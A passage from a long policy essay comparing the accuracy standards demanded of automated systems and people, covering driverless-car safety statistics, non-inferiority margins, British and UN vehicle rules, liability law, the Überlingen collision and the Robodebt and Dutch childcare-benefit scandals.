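At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths on average. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none over that distance and about a 20% chance of causing no more than one. So even a record of only one death would not settle whether the cars are safer than human drivers. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, since it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

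The figures for serious injuries put some limit on the number of deaths. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58, so at most about 3 of the crashes counted were fatal. The count leaves out any crash for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. Including deaths is important because a count of serious injuries alone would make a car look safe if it rarely injured people but killed someone whenever it crashed badly.

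Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that it would prevent deaths, but the simulations include only crashes that people have had, and a driverless car may also crash in ways that a person wouldn't.

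It is reasonable to infer from the drop in injuries that cars with 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers also kill fewer people, but nobody has yet measured the reduction in deaths directly.

### Parity is always parity within a tolerance

No study can show that a machine and a person have exactly the same error rate. The results always leave a range of plausible values for the machine's error rate, and some of them will be higher than the human rate unless the machine is clearly better. Failing to find a statistically significant difference doesn't prove parity either, because a study with very few cases may miss the difference even when the machine is dangerous.

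Researchers deal with this by choosing a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall they will accept. They conclude that the machine is "not inferior" if the worst plausible shortfall is within the margin. If *H* is the human error rate and *m* is the margin, the top of the plausible range for the machine's error rate must be below *H* × (1 + *m*). The MASAI breast-screening trial narrowly passed with a margin of 20%, but would have failed with a margin of 15% on the same data.

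A wider margin also makes the test much shorter, an option Kalra and Paddock mention but don't work out. Suppose driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Proving that they are better takes about 11 billion miles. By the same formula, proving that they are no more than 20% worse would take only about 2.8 billion, because the gap between the true death rate and the limit is twice as large and the distance needed falls with the square of the gap.

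That saving comes with a risk of more deaths. The United States had 39,345 road deaths in 2024, so if machines drove every mile, a 5% margin would allow almost 2,000 more a year. The machines might well do better than that, but the test wouldn't guarantee it. A regulator can use statistics to calculate how many miles a given margin requires, but not to decide how many extra deaths are acceptable while people find out how safe the machines are.

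The margin also has to apply to the right error. In the disease example, the machine raises fewer false alarms than the human reader and makes fewer errors in total, so it would easily pass a test based on either measure. But it misses twice as many patients as the reader, so it would fail a test that allowed it to miss at most 20% more. Researchers who chose the error or the margin after seeing the results could nearly always find a combination that the machine would pass.

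Margins can also add up. Suppose a hospital uses five versions of its software in succession. The first is allowed to make up to 5% more errors than the hospital's doctors, and each later version up to 5% more than the one before. The fifth could then make 28% more errors than the doctors, although every version had passed its test. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep comparing new versions with the original human benchmark, which gets harder once few doctors still do the work without software.

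## Whether machines should have to be more accurate than people

A non-inferiority margin lets a machine be slightly worse than people. A regulator could also set the margin in the other direction, and refuse any machine that isn't clearly better than they are. There are three main positions on this:

- Under a *parity standard*, a machine must do at least as well as the human benchmark. If a screening programme accepts a certain number of missed cancers from radiologists, it seems inconsistent to reject software that misses the same number.
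- Under a *superiority standard*, the machine must do better by some margin, such as half as many errors.
- Supporters of *early deployment* would allow a machine as soon as it is slightly better than the average person, because people are harmed while everyone waits for a better one.

These positions overlap, because how strict a standard is depends on which people the machine is compared with as well as how much better it must be. In the earlier illustration, sober drivers had about 61% of the average death rate, so a car that only matched them would cause about 39% fewer deaths than the average driver. Requiring a machine to match a careful person can therefore be stricter than requiring it to be slightly better than an average one.

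Some people would accept software that is less accurate than people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, ask whether a hospital should use software that is slightly less accurate than its staff if it reduces their workload. The answer probably depends on what patients would get otherwise. Software that finds 70% of cancers is a poor replacement for a radiologist who finds 80%, but it is much better than nothing in a town without a radiologist.

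### The lives lost by waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled road deaths in the United States under different policies. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The model combined assumptions about how much people drive, how quickly they adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Kalra and Groves ran it for hundreds of possible futures.

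After the first years, the 10% policy had saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the futures. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

For example, suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and driverless cars that are 10% safer take over a fifth of all driving. Deaths from that fifth fall from 8,000 a year to 7,200, saving 800 lives a year. If the cars then improve steadily until they are 90% safer after ten years, they are 50% safer on average over the decade and save about 40,000 lives, all of which would be lost if the country waited ten years for cars that were 90% safer.

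The argument against waiting is strongest if cars improve by driving on public roads, because waiting then also delays the safer cars that would follow. If companies could improve them just as quickly in private testing, waiting would lose only the early safety benefits.

The 800 lives depend on several other assumptions, and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with driverless cars | Result |
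| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 fewer |
| The cars are really 10% more dangerous than people | 8,000 | 8,800 | 800 more |
| The cars replace only sober drivers | 4,880 | 7,200 | 2,320 more |
| People travel 25% further because they can work or sleep on the way | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 more |

The worry in the second row is serious because measuring a 10% difference in deaths would take billions of miles of driving, which nobody can do before launch. A regulator that allows a "10% safer" car is therefore relying on a prediction. The third row uses the 61% figure again. Driverless taxis might well replace some drunk drivers, which would make the result better than in the original case. In the fourth row, the savings disappear once people travel about 11% further.

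A public backlash could also outweigh the lives saved by introducing driverless cars early. If a scandal took them all off the road for a year when they would have been 90% safer than human drivers, 7,200 more people would die. The early cars would have needed nine years to save that many. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. But regulators were also angry that Cruise hadn't been open with them about the dragging, so a stricter accuracy standard might not have prevented the backlash.

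Even so, Kalra and Groves make a good case against waiting for near-perfection. Their case for launching with a 10% advantage is weaker, because an advantage that small can't be established in advance.

### Koopman's objections to average safety

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, argues that a lower average death rate isn't enough to make them acceptable. One reason is that the average can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 70 in cars and 30 on foot. After driverless cars are introduced, 45 die in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths fall by 15%, but a third more pedestrians die, and pedestrians get none of the convenience of the cars.

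Koopman also objects that a good record doesn't excuse a particular act of bad driving. A person who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing to 30 years without an accident. A company whose cars repeatedly do something dangerous should have to correct it, however good their overall record is. American regulators already work this way to some extent. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, although they had a much better injury record than human drivers.

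Someone who favours early deployment might reply that banning the cars in the example would protect ten pedestrians but fail to protect 25 people in cars. Instead of banning the cars, a regulator can usually let them operate on condition that no group faces more risk than before, and can order the company to fix known faults. Neither requirement means the cars must be safer on average than human drivers, so Koopman's objections support extra rules more than they support a superiority standard.

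### Reasons to demand more from machines

Machines of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes, which are called *correlated errors*. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, about 65% of good applicants are refused at least once, but the chance that all ten lenders refuse the same person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, 90% of good applicants are never refused, and the other 10% are refused by every lender. The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary algorithms are wrong because of this systematic exclusion, since a single arbitrary refusal does much less harm.

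Requiring machines to be more accurate than people would do little for applicants whom every lender wrongly rejects. If ten lenders shared a model that wrongly rejected 5% of good applicants instead of 10%, that 5% would still be shut out everywhere. To shut out as few people as ten independent lenders with 10% error rates, the model would need an error rate of one in ten billion. Human lenders aren't fully independent either, because they may all see the same false missed payment in a credit file. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. Using different models or offering a proper appeal would do more for the people shut out.

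Correlated errors are harder to dismiss when many can happen at once. A faulty update could make every self-driving car in a fleet worse on the same day, which doesn't happen to human drivers. The usual precaution is to send an update to a few cars first.

Requiring machines to be more accurate than people could also protect against conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose a car is 20% safer than people on nine-tenths of its miles but three times as dangerous on the remaining tenth, in snow. Its overall crash rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.02 times the human rate, which is slightly worse. If it were 80% safer on the ordinary miles, it would be much safer than people overall, even with the same risk in snow. But a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous the car is in snow can't know what margin would be enough. It would be simpler to keep the car out of the snow until someone has tested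 it there.

Another argument for holding machines to a higher standard is that they can endanger people who haven't consented to the risk, such as a cyclist sharing the road with a driverless taxi. People do seem to accept more risk when they choose it, as the taxi's passenger does. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepted risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they had chosen than from ones imposed on them. But cyclists didn't choose to share the road with human drivers either. If the taxi is as safe for them as the driver it replaces, their risk hasn't increased. If it is more dangerous for them, they can object even under a standard that only requires machines to match people.

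Software is also cheaper to improve than people. Teaching every driver in a country to notice cyclists sooner would take years, while a company can update its whole fleet overnight. If a company could prevent many crashes cheaply, it seems wrong to let it stop improving its software once it has matched human drivers. This is a good argument for a duty to keep improving after launch, but not for delaying the launch, particularly if some improvements depend on data from the road. The duty would be to achieve whatever performance is possible at a reasonable cost, which could be far above the human level in one field and below it in another. Some software doesn't improve with use. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical software is usually locked, so it gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one.

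John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued for equal standards of explanation but reached a different conclusion about accuracy. Their 2019 paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, points out that people become complacent when they supervise a system that is reliable but imperfect. It concludes that, with some exceptions, nobody should use such a system for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people.

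They are right that if reviewers fail to catch the software's mistakes, the software has to make fewer of them. But this is still parity if the required accuracy is what the old process achieved. In breast screening, the old process was two radiologists and an arbitration panel, so software working alone would have to be more accurate than one radiologist just to match it. The argument therefore supports comparing the new arrangement as a whole with the old one. It supports requiring greater accuracy than the old process only when nobody can predict how much checking people will do.

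### How many errors people say they would accept

When a Copenhagen hospital introduced software for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, the software misdiagnosed the first patient. Lenskjold and colleagues, who work there, were surprised by how sceptical this made them, and polled the radiology department's staff at a morning meeting in February 2022. On average, staff said they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

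The poll was small and informal. It included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and everyone answered the question about people first. The researchers excluded one of the 45 participants, an outlier who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. In an earlier test the software had an error rate of 13%, and human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The staff therefore wanted AI to have about half the error rate that people actually had.

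A much larger survey found no general demand that algorithms be more accurate than people. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Participants estimated how many errors credit scores make and said how many they would accept, then answered similar questions about predicting reoffending, judging job applicants and assessing whether someone lives healthily. For these three tasks, half the participants were asked about algorithms and the other half about human experts.

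The two halves did not differ consistently. Participants were slightly less tolerant of algorithms that judged job applicants. People over 29 would accept one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms, while younger people would accept about four more from algorithms.

Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers asked their questions. Each Danish participant answered about people and then about AI, which encourages comparison, while each German participant answered about only one. The Danish staff had also just seen the software fail.

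The German participants were strict with both algorithms and experts. They expected errors in about 20% to 30% of cases but would accept only 5% to 7%. These answers don't make a usable standard, because both algorithms and experts may be unable to meet it, and the survey didn't cover what would happen then. Even these rates can produce a lot of mistakes. Among 1,000 people, of whom 21 will default on a loan, a credit score with acceptable error rates could miss one defaulter and flag 58 people who would have repaid, who would make up nearly three-quarters of everyone it flagged.

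*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes a study in which people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about accuracy and about having the result checked. It mattered little to them whether a person or AI made the decision or checked it, but in written comments several said that AI shouldn't be used at all.

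Studies have mostly found that people want driverless cars to be much safer than cars with human drivers. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China for a 2019 study, describing different death rates to them. The researchers compared the rates that people tolerated for each kind of car and estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Half of the participants hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

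In 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she is safer than 80% of drivers would think she gains nothing from a car that is 10% safer than the average. She may be overrating herself, but the average driver still isn't the appropriate comparison for everyone. The studies measured whether people would want to use such a car, which is a different question from whether the law should let others use it.

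### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and use it to decide which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*.

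Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three safety standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone who replied to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

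The draft sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department points out that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, and gives several reasons for not going further:

- Nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent". When respondents described how such a car would behave, most of their examples also fitted the lower standard.
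- A higher British standard would differ from the UN's draft regulation, and manufacturers would have to meet additional requirements.
- This would probably delay the cars and the lives they are expected to save.

The last reason is a version of Kalra and Groves's argument. A report by the consultancy DG Cities provided some evidence on the other side, finding that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

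The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no driverless cars operating at scale, so companies couldn't collect enough data for a statistically significant result in the short to medium term. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The transport secretary also has to decide whether to authorise the cars before they start driving, when their collision rate isn't yet known. The calculation of miles for deaths showed how hard it is to collect enough data. But APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, had argued that injuries per mile should be the central measure, and the government could have set a target for later years without requiring one for authorisation.

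The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about how cars should behave. For example, they should obey traffic laws, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and keep within the limits of their design. One principle is that they should improve safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which partly answers Koopman's worry about pedestrians.

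The department believes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will also be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but untested. A car could pass every test of good driving and still have a rare fault that no human driver has, like the one that made software brake for the full moon. But the Act requires the government to assess the cars' performance every year, so the government might find such a fault later.

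It is also unclear how good a careful and competent driver is. Under the draft, any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo couldn't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, and other companies will have the same problem. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more demanding definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

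The evidence of public support is ambiguous in the same way. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, with 84 participants. Most rejected the average driver as a benchmark. Many found "careful and competent" vague, but support for it grew once they understood that it was a higher standard. One participant wanted cars to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another thought they should get the same leniency as human drivers.

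The researchers had shown participants a picture that presented "careful and competent" as a "golden standard", and they recommend defining it as the standard of "the very best drivers". The government's draft only requires comparison with people who are sober and attentive and who obey the rules, so participants may have supported a higher standard than the one proposed.

The department left out three possible principles, including explainability. It says that explainability and cyber security are "best dealt with elsewhere", and it refers readers to another document for cyber security, but it doesn't say where it will deal with explainability. The omission makes some sense, because the principles are for deciding whether a car can drive safely and legally, and a car can do that without producing explanations. Explanations matter more after a crash, and the Act separately provides for investigations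 and access to data. However, the workshop researchers concluded that companies may need to show how their cars interpret the road and decide what to do. It would be better to require the necessary records before the cars go on sale, because a company can't recover data that it never stored.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the trade body ITS UK supported the draft but asked for clear definitions and objective measures. The minister Lightwood announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final version is expected to go to Parliament in 2027. The full system for authorising cars is due in the second half of that year.

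### The same standard in a UN regulation

The UN's forum on vehicle rules approved its first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. They require the systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft didn't set a single numerical threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough to sell. It must also keep monitoring its cars after they go on sale and fit them with a device that records safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

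Countries voted on identical rules under two agreements, because the United States, Canada and China don't belong to the older one (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The older agreement has 62 parties, and a car approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The rules aren't yet in force under that agreement. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

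The shared wording may still lead to different standards. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the idea of a competent and careful driver (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). One company might compare its car with a model of an ideal driver's reactions, while another might use a list of good behaviours. Since approval in one country lets a company sell in others, companies would have a reason to apply where the authorities interpret the phrase most leniently.

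### What courts compare the machine with

Courts also set a standard when they decide who pays for an injury. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at dusk. If a person was driving, a court applying the law of negligence asks whether a reasonably careful driver would have avoided the crash. A driver who took reasonable care isn't liable, however badly the cyclist is hurt. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held even a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver.

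If the car was driving itself, the cyclist may have a claim against its manufacturer for a defective product, without having to prove that anyone was careless. In Europe, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under that test, a car could be safer than any human driver and still be defective if a cheap change to its software would have saved the cyclist. But if no better design was feasible, the manufacturer could win even though an attentive person might have seen the cyclist.

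Some lawyers would bring the two standards together. William Widen and Koopman propose treating the software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same care as a human driver, with the manufacturer paying if it falls short. The cyclist would then only have to show that the car had driven badly, and wouldn't need experts to find the fault in its code. This would apply parity to each crash, so a good average record would be no defence. Ryan Abbott suggests that once machines are safer than people, courts should eventually hold people to the machine's standard. That would be hard on someone who drives carefully but can't react as quickly as a computer.

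The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It classes software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by its failure to provide a security update. An older product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a company doesn't have to match every rival.

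The directive also puts manufacturers of opaque systems at a legal disadvantage. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a lender wrongly refuses someone a loan because of a faulty credit model, the loss is purely financial, so the applicant would have to rely on other laws.

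## Why the answers differ between sectors

A pilot must follow an order from collision-avoidance software, even if a human air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. In Texas, an insurer may not let software deny payment for an operation on medical grounds. Both rules could be right, because the two decisions differ in ways that affect whether they need explaining, whether a human must be involved, and how accurate the software must be compared with people.

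### Seven features of a decision

The arguments about explanation, human involvement and accuracy keep returning to the same few facts about a decision:

- *Can anyone observe the right outcome later?* Many missed cancers surface eventually, so a good record can partly replace an explanation of each score. For jailed defendants the outcome is missing, so an accuracy figure is worth less, and reasons and human judgement have to do more of the work.
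- *Can someone undo the error?* A lender can still grant a loan next week. A human can then come in on appeal, and parity may be enough to start with. If the error is permanent, both the check and the proof of accuracy have to come first.
- *How much time is there?* A deadline of a few seconds rules out reading an explanation, and usually a human check too, whatever the other features suggest. Designers then have to prove accuracy in advance and keep records for later. This applies only to deadlines that the situation imposes, not to ones an organisation chooses in order to save money.
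- *Can the decision subject act on reasons?* An applicant can correct a false missed payment, so she has a strong claim to reasons and to a person who will hear her objection. A woman whose scan scored 3 can do much less with the reasons for the 3.
- *Does the decision exercise public authority?* Nobody can take her custom to another court or benefits office. This favours explanation, and also a human who can make exceptions and answer for the result.
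- *Would disclosure invite gaming?* If so, the sensitive parts should go only to an auditor or a court, and people flagged by secret criteria need a human reviewer all the more.
- *Who bears the risk, and who gains from mistakes?* If the risk falls on outsiders, such as cyclists near a driverless taxi, no group should become worse off. If an organisation saves money with each wrongful refusal, it has little reason to look for its errors, so someone should check its refusals.

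The middle three columns of the table give the answers these features favour, and the last gives actual practice.

| Decision | Explanation | Human involvement | Accuracy | Actual practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening scans | Mainly of the system as a whole | For doubtful scans, once trials show this is safe | No more missed cancers than the present process | A radiologist still reads nearly every scan |
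| Consumer credit | Specific reasons for each refusal | On appeal | Parity, checked for each group | Reasons in the US and EU; a right to human intervention in the EU |
| Public benefits | Full reasons and published rules of entitlement | Before anyone loses money | Very few wrongful refusals or debts | Varies widely; Robodebt met none of these conditions |
| Pretrial detention | Full reasons | A judge, before detention | Clearly better than judges, because missing outcomes make parity hard to show | A judge decides, often with a risk score |
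| Driving | Records for use after a crash | None in the moment | At least that of a careful driver, with no group worse off | Similar in Britain's draft principles and the UN rules |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A clear order, with records for later | Someone to carry out the order, not to reconsider it | Much better than people can manage in seconds | Pilots must follow the order unless that would endanger the aircraft |
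| Weapons | In confidence, to legislators and investigators | Before each attack, if there is time | Fewer civilian deaths than with soldiers | No binding treaty; national policies differ |

Anyone who draws up such a list already knows roughly how each sector works, so a good fit proves little and the mismatches are more informative.

Screening programmes use more human readers than the features suggest. Caution may explain this, since the largest trials had a radiologist read every scan and Vara got its certificate only in September 2026. If outcome studies show good results and programmes still don't reduce the number of readers, caution will be a poor explanation.

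Credit is a stranger case because the rules differ even though a loan has the same features in Ohio as in Austria. Applicants in both places can demand reasons. But American law gives someone refused by software no general right to have a human involved, while European law does, at least when the decision is fully automated. Neither system requires lenders to prove to applicants that their scores are accurate. The American regulation on equal credit requires a statistically sound scoring system mainly as a condition for using an applicant's age in the score.

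Courts demand less explanation than one would expect, even though judges exercise public authority and defendants are present to object. The Loomis ruling allowed a risk score calculated by a secret method to be used in sentencing. But in 2019 Idaho barred developers of pretrial risk tools from claiming trade secrecy, so courts evidently don't need the methods to be secret.

With weapons, practice fits the table best where the enemy sets the pace. Ships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. In Iran, by contrast, commanders chose the pace of more than 1,000 strikes a day.

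### Überlingen: when the machine outranks the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision is close, orders the crew to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

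According to the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending until it hit the Boeing, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

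The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued instructions. He was covering two workstations alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the crash but couldn't get through by phone.

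The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, so the crew weren't simply ignoring the rules. The BFU also found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to the controllers.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions whatever a controller told them. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug. The British version, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft.

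Time explains much of this. A controller also works with older information, because TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar, according to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*. But Überlingen suggests an eighth feature, which is whether a decision has to fit with someone else's. The Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. If every crew followed TCAS 90% of the time and used its own judgement otherwise, both crews would comply in only 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9), assuming their choices were independent. A pilot's override can therefore be dangerous even when the pilot's judgement is as good as the machine's. A radiologist's override usually doesn't carry this risk, because nobody else is acting on the software's verdict on the same scan.

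The pilot still flies the manoeuvre and, under the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3201 General*, remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. This gives pilots some room to disobey, but they do so more often than the rule intends. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, checked radar recordings of 1,184 TCAS orders. FlightGlobal reports that after eight seconds, crews were following only 38% of the orders correctly, not following nearly 24%, and doing the opposite of 33%.

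Most of these orders were to level off, which is less dramatic than diving or climbing. But when TCAS told crews to climb or descend, they also went the wrong way in up to 22% of cases. Eurocontrol couldn't show statistically that this had reduced safety. The errors do show that it is hard to make people obey a machine by rule alone, and that people in a hurry may trust a machine too little as well as too much.

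One response is to have the autopilot carry out the collision-avoidance order instead of the pilot. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes a function that does this. About a third of A330s and a third of A320-family aircraft had it in September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

The logic behind the orders is also becoming harder to understand. ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS, has been approved for European airspace since March 2025, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, whereas ACAS Xa looks up its orders in a large table of numbers that a computer optimised. Regulators could accept this because simulated encounters show how often the system prevents a collision, and a pilot half a minute from a possible collision has no use for an explanation.

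### Robodebt: a simple rule that people couldn't contest

In public benefits, these features support the opposite answers. The Robodebt scheme involved no emergency, old payslips showed the right answers, and the people concerned could have supplied facts the government lacked. The government also had power over them and stood to gain from its own mistakes.

Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's account of how the scheme worked. Australia's Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years. Its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer what it had paid and when. From 2015 the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, and wanted most of them done online without its staff.

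The software compared the records and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't, it averaged their pay over the period the employer had reported and calculated any debt from that. It didn't learn from data. The government had considered using AI, but advisers warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. The averaging rule was easy to understand, but the debt notices didn't explain it.

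The other failures came from decisions by officials and ministers. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. People had to disprove debts going back as far as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

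In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. The department went ahead, and by late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase.

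The right to human review led to corrections of individual debts but didn't change the rule that produced them. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department complied in each case but went on averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal the rulings, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public.

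The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that this method couldn't establish a debt. By then the Robodebt scheme had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled unpaid debts. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million.

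In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that one intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated decisions come with a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation and business rules that independent experts can examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Carney, who had ruled against income averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, thinks later reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual cases but do too little about harm to whole groups. A cheap audit comparing a few hundred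 averaged debts with real payslips would have revealed the error before the department sent out 20,000 letters a week.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch affair involved a more sophisticated algorithm, but officials and judges probably caused more of the harm than the algorithm did. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. The government resigned over this in January 2021.

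From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For some years the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor in the score. Although a human reviewed the high-scoring applications, Amnesty International's 2021 report, *Xenophobic Machines*, said that the officials were not told why the model had rated them as risky.

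The model chose whom to check but didn't decide how much anyone had to repay. Many parents came under suspicion in other ways. In one case, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency.

The debts were so large because of a legal interpretation. If a parent had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €500 of her own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often with little evidence.

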